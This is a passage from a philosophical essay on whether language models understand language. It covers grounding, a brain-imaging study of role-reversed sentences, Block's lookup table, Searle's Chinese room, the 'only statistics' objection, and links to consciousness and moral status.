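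Images therefore remove the second premise for many current models, but they don't remove every doubt about grounding. A photograph reaches the model as another list of numbers, so one can still ask what makes an internal state about dogs rather than patterns of pixels. Mollo and Millière hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer to things. Photographs also can't show what "although" means or what a mortgage is, though Harnad's zebra example suggests that a learner could define many words using a few that it can connect to pictures.

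The results of actions may matter more. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. A model that writes programs, runs them and learns from the results observes those inputs and outputs, so by their definition nothing prevents it from learning what programs mean.

The nearest equivalent for English is another person's reaction. If a model closes the wrong window and the user writes "No, I meant the one in the kitchen", the correction is evidence of what the user meant. The model can use it for the rest of the conversation, and developers can use many such exchanges in later training. But the correction reaches the model as text, so it helps only if the model already has some understanding of "kitchen".

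### Meaning as relations among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the demand for reference more directly. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, that is, how it relates to other concepts. "Unicorn" means something although no unicorns exist, and much of what people know about "aunt" lies in its relations to "mother", "sister" and "niece". A model that has learned such relations would have learned an important part of meaning. To check whether a model has learned them, researchers would need to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

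But relations between words can't by themselves determine what a word refers to. In an exact mirror image of our world, people would write the same sentences as we do, including "The heart is on the left", but their hearts would be on the side that we call the right. A model trained on their text would have exactly the same weights as one trained on ours if both started from the same random numbers. So if "left" refers to different sides in the two worlds, the difference can't come from anything inside the models.

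Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that models capture important aspects of meaning. They could also explain reference by the history of a word's use, as Mandelkern and Linzen do, since that history differs between the two worlds. But on their view it matters whether the relations among a model's internal states resemble those in a person, and researchers can investigate that with brain scans.

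### Sentences with their roles reversed

For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (*eLife*, 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they read 108 sentences. The sentences were divided into six groups of 18, and the sentences in each group shared many words. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which use the same words but describe different events.

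For every pair of sentences *a* and *b*, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two representations were. A model's score was

rank correlation, over all pairs, between brain similarity(*a*, *b*) and model similarity(*a*, *b*)

The score is high if sentences that produce similar brain activity also have similar representations in the model. Over all 5,778 pairs, every approach in the main comparison scored above zero, and the differences were fairly small, because most of the sentences are easy to tell apart by their words. The harder test used only the 918 pairs in which both sentences came from the same group. The table shows the scores for the brain's language areas, next to scores against the ratings of about 500 other people, who judged how similar the sentences were in meaning.

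| How the sentences were represented or rated | Match with brain activity | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers, mean score of five | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of how the parts of the sentence relate | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate each pair | – | 0.838 |
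| People's own ratings | About 0 | – |

Averaging the word meanings gives the cameraman's sentence and the director's the same representation, because they contain the same words. The brain patterns for such pairs tended to differ, which explains this method's strongly negative score. The transformers did better but still represented reversed sentences too similarly. Of the eight tested, all but DefSent had negative scores on these pairs. The best match came from a method that sorts the words by role, such as who acts and what is acted on, and then compares them role by role.

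None of the eight is a leading model of 2026. The most recent was the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and several were built to summarise a sentence in a single list of numbers. Fodor and colleagues conclude only that transformers don't represent who did what to whom as the brain does. They stress that transformers do encode this information, and the result doesn't show that these models confuse the cameraman with the director. GPT-4, which is a transformer, gave ratings closer to people's than any other method's, and the researchers used it to sort the words by role for the method that best matched the brain.

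A little geometry shows how a model can contain the roles and still give the reversed sentences similar representations. Suppose that a representation is the sum of a part for the words, of length 3, and a part for their roles, of length 1, at right angles to the first. Reversing the roles leaves the first part unchanged and turns the second in a new direction, at right angles to both. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two representations, is then

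(3² + 0) / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

By this measure the sentences look almost the same, but a circuit that reads only the second part can separate them perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that models use information about words' roles in a sentence. The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста* reports a preprint by researchers at Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft. They found that language models store words together with their roles, and that they could change a word's role by intervening inside the model. When they moved "smart" inside a model that had been given "The spy helped the smart poet", it behaved as if it had been given "The smart spy helped the poet". Such changes worked in about 90 per cent of cases on average.

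Other researchers have found a closer match between brains and models. HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words* (2026) describes a study in which people listened to a story, and their later brain responses matched deeper layers of the models. But in an ordinary story, the words change along with the structure, so a match may come mostly from the words. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024) reached that conclusion by comparing artificial neural networks with brain scans. The *eLife* study's reversed sentences are therefore a better, though narrower, test of structure.

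In reviews published with *When word order matters*, an earlier version of the *eLife* study, one reviewer noted that a transformer beat every other model when the comparison included all the sentences. The reviewer worried that the sentences' appearance on screen might explain part of the result, and that some scores changed from positive to negative under a different measure of similarity. Fodor and colleagues report that the four main approaches ranked the same when they controlled for activity in the brain's visual areas. Even the best score, 0.070, is very small, partly because brain scans are noisy.

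### What likeness to the brain can show

This kind of comparison can show whether a transformer is a good scientific model of how people read, and it can suggest which mistakes to look for, such as confusion over who did what to whom. It is much less useful for deciding whether a system understands a sentence. People's own ratings of the sentences hardly matched the brain activity, yet nobody would conclude that the raters had failed to understand them. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain part of this, since the raters compared pairs of sentences while the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time. If a change of task can have that effect among people, a poor match between a person and a model could also have little to do with understanding.

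A perfect match wouldn't answer Bender and Koller's objection either. They base their denial that the octopus understands on what he has had access to, not on how his brain compares with ours. The method in the *eLife* study compares the relations between sentences in one system with those in another. A reader in the mirror-image world could have the same pattern of similarities as a reader in ours, but her word "left" would still refer to the opposite side.

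## The objections from process and from consciousness

Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on text to fail some sufficiently sensitive test. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle instead suppose that a machine converses perfectly, and argue that even this would not be enough for it to think or understand.

### Block's lookup table

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, so his argument applies equally to a definition of understanding based only on behaviour.

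He describes a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. A one-hour test limits how much anyone can type, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers writes out every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

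This machine would pass the test, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence of his own intelligence.

Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if its recordings had come into existence by a cosmic accident, so borrowed cleverness can't be the whole explanation. He thinks it is unintelligent because it only matches strings of text. It lacks a "richness" of information processing, though he admits that he can't say exactly what this richness is. He doesn't require a machine to work as people do, since he thinks Martians whose minds worked on quite different principles could still be intelligent.

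### The size of the table

Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Block mentions that space could be saved by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge could say. The number of possibilities then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, so the tree needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ final replies. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so that is still about 10⁶⁷⁰ replies for every atom.

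Nobody could build this machine, but Block's argument only requires it to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. A definition of "triangle" that some four-sided figure could meet would be wrong even if nobody had ever drawn the figure. Likewise, understanding can't consist in behaviour if something that understands nothing could behave exactly as if it understood.

Behaviour can still be excellent evidence, because if no table could hold the answers to an hour of unrestricted questions, a machine that answers them all must be doing something other than looking them up in a table. Leyton-Brown and Shoham, who define understanding by performance, could rely on this argument in practice. But to defend the definition itself, they would have to say that Block's table understands, as they already say of a table that covers a small subject.

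One objection is that a person could go on talking indefinitely, whereas the table runs out after an hour. Block replies that people die too. The objector might then say that a person *would* go on forever if given unlimited memory and freedom from boredom, but this is a claim about the mechanisms inside the person, and Block's point is that intelligence depends on such mechanisms. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process inside it, shows that it lacks intelligence. This reply has some force, since the machine couldn't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished. But Block points out that a castaway who has missed twenty-five years of news can still be intelligent.

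### Why a functionalist can agree

A functional definition of understanding concerns what a system can do. Functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, is easy to confuse with it, but identifies a mental state by its causal role, including its effects on other states inside the system. In Block's example, pain tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and action to move the damaged part of the body away from whatever is damaging it. On this view, two systems could therefore behave alike but have different mental states. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* explains that functionalists think judging by behaviour alone attributes minds to some things that don't have them.

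Block's machine is a good example. If the judge says that her sister has a peanut allergy, no state of the machine represents the allergy and combines with another state that represents satay. The machine keeps track only of its place in the list of conversations. A functionalist can therefore accept Block's conclusion and add a condition on internal organisation, so that a system understands if it replies sensibly *and* its replies come from states that are related in the right way. Freeborn, for instance, requires a model of the subject that compresses the data, which Block's machine does not have.

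The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a very weak condition of this kind to Block: the system must not use a method whose resource needs explode as the conversation gets longer, as the size of the table does. Block answers with a dilemma. If the system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to be practical, some efficient version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because our own minds may only postpone it. A condition that comes in degrees, like Freeborn's, largely escapes the dilemma, since people can meet it by compressing far more than the table does. But anyone who adds a condition on a system's internal workings, however weak, gives up the claim that behaviour is enough.

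Block didn't intend his lookup table to help functionalists. Critics of functionalism had imagined a robot that looks like a person but is run by a crowd of tiny people who copy the organisation of a human mind. Some functionalists replied that hidden differences can't matter if they never affect behaviour. The lookup table undermines that reply. A better reply is that the crowd, unlike the table, copies the organisation of a mind, but functionalists then have to say which parts of that organisation matter.

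### Whether a language model is a table

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the comparison with Block's machine as its null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until there is evidence against it. It concludes that impressive performance isn't enough to reject the hypothesis and researchers also have to examine how models learn and what happens inside them.

Size alone rules out the simplest version of the comparison. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, but a model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers to handle them. By Block's estimate, a table with a trillion entries couldn't hold a reply to every sensible opening sentence. The model must therefore calculate most of its replies, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, denies that pre-training produces "a table of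 canned completions". In principle, one could list the model's output for every input, and the list would behave exactly as the model does. This repeats Block's argument, since the model and the list would still work differently.

A model that calculates can also memorise. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, but reports that large models can store individual training examples in superposition. Experiments on arithmetic have found both general procedures and rules that each cover only some cases. We therefore have to compare models with Block's machine answer by answer. A model that recites a famous poem is working rather like that machine, but when a model advises against the satay, probably nobody wrote that reply for that conversation.

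### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responds to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. "Strong AI" is Searle's name for the claim that such a program literally understands the story. Weak AI, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, is the view that computers only simulate thought, though the simulation can help us study the mind, just as weather simulations help us study the weather.

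Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the writing contains a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice he becomes so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. The argument is:

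1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, whoever runs that program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run any program by following its rules by hand.
3. He would not understand Chinese as a result.
4. So running a program, whatever program it is, isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

*Representation in large language models* describes Searle's room as a lookup table, but Searle allows the rules to be any program, which could include every weight of a language model. No condition on how the program is organised would satisfy him, so his conclusion is much stronger than Block's.

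To run a language model with 100 billion weights by hand, Searle would have to do about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one a second, the first token would take him more than 6,000 years, and a reply of 300 tokens nearly two million years. He would surely still know no Chinese, but it is less obvious that our intuitions about a man with a rulebook tell us much about so large a process.

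### The replies to Searle

According to the systems reply, premise 1 concerns only the man, who is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

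A defender can say that Searle's head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thinks this is absurd because the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which shapes follow which. He adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

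Searle's answer has a gap, because what is false of a person can be true of a part of him. A man's immune system can distinguish measles from mumps even if he can't. Searle would no doubt say that "distinguish" is only a metaphor here, and it may be. But he needs an argument that the Chinese system's understanding is also only a metaphor, and the man's ignorance of Chinese isn't one. A functionalist can also deny that the stomach understands, because its states aren't related to one another in the way that beliefs about restaurants are. The systems reply shows how the system could understand even though the man doesn't, but Searle is right that it doesn't prove that the system does.

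The robot reply adds a camera and limbs, so that the program controls a robot that can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, following the rules as before. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a camera would let the *man* learn Chinese, but a weaker one to those who think meaning depends on grounding, since they can say that the connection to hamburgers belongs to the robot as a whole.

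In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle finds this an odd reply from supporters of strong AI, who had thought that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He replaces the computer with a man who opens and shuts valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

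The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn responded with a different case, in which surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one by one with chips that do the same job. She would keep talking exactly as before, but if the chips lacked the right causal powers, at some point she would stop meaning anything by her words. Searle allows that materials other than brain tissue might have those powers, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. Biologists can measure whether photosynthesis has occurred, but Searle gives no comparable test for understanding.

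The following table compares the verdicts on four imagined systems, all of which converse perfectly in Chinese.

| System | By conversation alone | Functionalist | Searle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine, with Chinese recordings | Understands | Does not understand | Does not understand |
| Room whose program is organised like a speaker's mind | Understands | The whole system understands | Does not understand |
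| Water pipes that copy a speaker's brain | Understands | The whole system understands | Does not understand |
| Native speaker | Understands | Understands | Understands |

### Programs, behaviour and circuits

Searle denies that anything understands *solely* because it runs a certain program. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards human beings as machines that do. His argument also places no limit on what a computer can do. He supposes from the start that the answers are perfect, so no exam result could count against him.

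He even accepts behaviour as evidence of understanding. If a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, he thinks we would be right to attribute understanding to it until we had a reason not to, such as learning that a formal program fully explained its behaviour. When critics ask how he knows that other people understand anything, he replies that he is asking what we attribute to them when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

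*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that if "real" understanding makes no difference to what a system does, it is a "mere epiphenomenon that need not concern us", meaning a by-product with no effects of its own. That is reasonable for someone who only wants a letter translated, but it doesn't show that Searle is wrong. People also care about some things that may not show in behaviour. If two animals behaved identically and only one felt pain, most people would want to know which.

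When researchers suppress the preeclampsia feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's recommendation changes. Searle could reply that this finding only describes the program in more detail. He accepts that a formal state can produce the next state when the machine is running, and the intervention shows no more than that. A man with pencil and paper could carry out the same steps, including the suppression, without knowing any medicine. If premises 1 to 3 are sound, they apply to every circuit researchers could find in a language model, so no such discovery would count against the argument.

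Circuits matter more to one step in Searle's answer to the systems reply. He says that the English and Chinese systems in his head are "not even remotely alike", because one draws inferences about restaurants and the other only puts shapes in order. This is partly a claim about how the two systems are organised, so it could turn out to be false. If descriptions in several languages activated the same hamburger state in a program, and that state combined with one for being burned to predict an angry customer, the two systems would be somewhat alike. Searle could still insist that only one of them knows what a hamburger is, but he would have to argue from grounding or experience rather than from the crudeness of the rules.

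Block thinks a system's organisation can determine whether it is intelligent. He holds that some symbol-manipulating systems run by little people are intelligent, and that others are not because their states don't cause one another in the way ours do. Someone who agrees with him should therefore be very interested in the circuits inside a language model, while someone who agrees with Searle can consider them irrelevant.

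### "Only statistics"

A more common objection is that language models only do statistics, or only multiply matrices. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan gives a careful version in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024). He argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. On his account, a user who types those words into a bare language model is really asking which words tend to come next in human text. He is more open to using everyday words like "knows" for larger systems that can check their answers against the world.

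Shanahan's distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle what a given model has. A model might have learned only the word, or it might also be able to tell a driver in Kigali which way to go and which border she will reach. Lin finds some truth in the slogan "just autocomplete" because developers train base models to predict the next token. But the training task is not a complete account of a finished product, which may also search for documents, run programs and act on the results.

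The appeal to matrix multiplication is weaker still. A network with random weights performs the same number of multiplications as a trained network of the same design but produces gibberish, so multiplying matrices can't be what distinguishes the two. Similarly, it would be true that a doctor's brain only moves charged particles across membranes, but this would be equally true of the brain of someone who had never studied medicine.

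Queloz and Beckmann build on this point in what they call the reintroduction argument, that anyone who sorts trustworthy from untrustworthy pattern-matching is still using the concept of understanding under another name. Past scores don't tell their doctor whether to trust a diagnosis in an unusual case, so she has to ask about the process behind it. They think her questions will be ones that philosophers have already used to explain understanding:

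- Would the diagnosis change if the facts that cause the disease were different? Some philosophers define understanding as a grasp of what an outcome depends on.
- Would it stay the same under irrelevant changes, and would the method work in new cases? For Hills and others, understanding is an ability of this sort.
- Does it fit with what the model says about the disease's course and treatment? Kvanvig and Grimm emphasise such connections.
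- Has the model found a rule behind the cases? Friedman and Kitcher emphasise unification.

Imagine, though, a hotel with two thermostats. One responds to the temperature, while the other runs on a timer and has kept its rooms comfortable only because the weather has been regular. Before a cold spell, the manager needs to know which is which, and she can't learn this from the record of past comfort. Like the doctor, she has to ask about the process inside. But nobody would conclude that the better thermostat understands temperature, so the need to distinguish reliable from unreliable processes doesn't by itself show that understanding is involved.

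Queloz and Beckmann could reply that the manager has to ask only one simple question, whereas the doctor has to ask all four about an open-ended range of cases. That difference is real, because when a system can explain, predict, adapt to changes and connect one case with another, "understands" is a much more informative description than "reliable". Queloz and Beckmann also claim only that the doctor needs a recognisable descendant of the ordinary concept, which they then revise to fit language models.

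So the argument works against people who think that calling models "only statistics" removes the need to distinguish between them. It shows that a concept very like understanding is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for deciding what to trust. Whether a model that fits this concept *really* understands depends on whether there is more to understanding than the four questions cover. Searle thinks there is, because a symbol must also mean something to the system that uses it. Trust doesn't require that, since a pocket calculator deserves a great deal of trust even though its symbols mean nothing to it.

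### Whether understanding has to be conscious

Searle's 1980 paper was about meaning, but in later writings he used the Chinese room to argue about consciousness. The example may be so persuasive because we imagine being the man in the room and notice that it wouldn't *feel* to him as though he were reading a story.

The philosopher David Bourget argues in *The role of consciousness in grasping and understanding* (2017) that understanding is closely connected to experience. A person who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, but she doesn't seem to fully grasp the thought. Bourget compares two explanations of what she lacks. On the inferential theory, grasping a thought is a matter of how one uses it in reasoning, while on the phenomenal theory it is a matter of conscious experience. He finds the phenomenal theory more plausible.

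A defender of the inferential theory could say that this woman also lacks an ability, since she can't pick out a ripe tomato by its colour. But if she wore a device that told her the name of the colour in front of her, she could sort tomatoes, and something would still seem to be missing. Bourget's argument is therefore strong for colour, and it would apply equally to a language model that wrote well about red.

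It is much harder to extend to other subjects. No experience is obviously required to understand a mortgage, or why 36 + 59 is 95. Some philosophers reply that thinking has an experience of its own, apart from any sights or sounds. Galen Strawson gives the example of Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ, apparently because only Jacques understands. Similarly, the sentence "The lamb is too hot to eat" feels different when one stops thinking of dinner and thinks of an animal in the sun.

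Sceptics attribute the difference to mental images, inner speech and feelings such as interest or boredom. Jacques may picture the minister who has just resigned, while Jack hears a blur. The dispute is hard to resolve because both sides rely on introspection. But even if Jacques has a special experience of understanding, that experience might be an effect of his understanding rather than the understanding itself.

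There are good reasons to distinguish understanding from consciousness. A doctor in dreamless sleep still understands preeclampsia, though she isn't experiencing anything. Bourget's supporters can say that she understands because she could consciously grasp the subject if she woke up, which makes understanding a capacity for experience. But she also has the capacity to diagnose patients, and it isn't clear why understanding should be the capacity for experience rather than the capacity to diagnose.

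People can also process meaning without being aware of it. In a 1998 experiment, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues asked people whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before each number, they flashed another one too briefly for anyone to see consciously. People answered faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5. Naccache and Dehaene later found the same effect with hidden numbers that people had never had to respond to, which suggests that people had not merely learned to associate certain shapes with certain buttons. The unseen number had its effect through its size, although comparing a number with 5 is only a very small part of understanding arithmetic.

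Chalmers's distinction between being able to explain something, being able to use it, and experiencing one's understanding of it seems the most sensible way to describe these cases. People can reserve "understanding" for the experience, but the achromatic woman could write an excellent textbook on colour vision without experiencing colour. Those who use the word this way should therefore say that a model lacks the experience, and not predict that it will fail to explain or use what it has learned.

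Someone who separates understanding from consciousness in this way can accept evidence of functional understanding without deciding whether a model is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues likewise took no position on experience in their workspace research on Claude. Their evidence would bear on consciousness only when combined with a theory of what consciousness is, and Searle and supporters of global workspace theory disagree about which theory is right.

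### What would follow for moral status

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake, so that people can wrong it and not just damage it. Functional understanding of medicine would not by itself give a model moral status. Jeremy Bentham wrote of animals in 1789 that the question was not whether they could reason or talk but whether they could suffer, and many philosophers agree. A mouse can be in pain without understanding anything about medicine, while a diagnostic program might understand a great deal and have no experiences that could go well or badly for it. Lin also warns against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs, desires or moral standing.

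Some philosophers think that a system could also have moral status because it is an agent, with goals of its own that others can frustrate. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treated agency as a possible route to moral status, alongside consciousness, in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). Understanding is more relevant here, since a system can hardly pursue complicated goals without understanding its situation. But a system could understand a request, or a threat to switch it off, without wanting anything. Showing that it had goals of its own would require evidence of stable preferences that guide its actions across different situations.

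Functional understanding might also be indirect evidence of consciousness. If a functionalist theory of consciousness is true, some of the organisation that lets a system use one piece of knowledge for many purposes might also help to make it conscious. Searle would give this evidence no weight, because a program run in the Chinese room could have the same organisation. A supporter of global workspace theory could give it considerable weight, provided the model's organisation was close enough to the one the theory describes.

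If a model had moral status for some other reason, its understanding would affect how people could harm it. A being that understands the future can dread it, and one that understands promises can suffer when someone breaks them. A being that understands neither, such as a newborn baby, can still be harmed through pain. Showing that a language model doesn't understand what it writes would therefore not show that people may treat it however they like.
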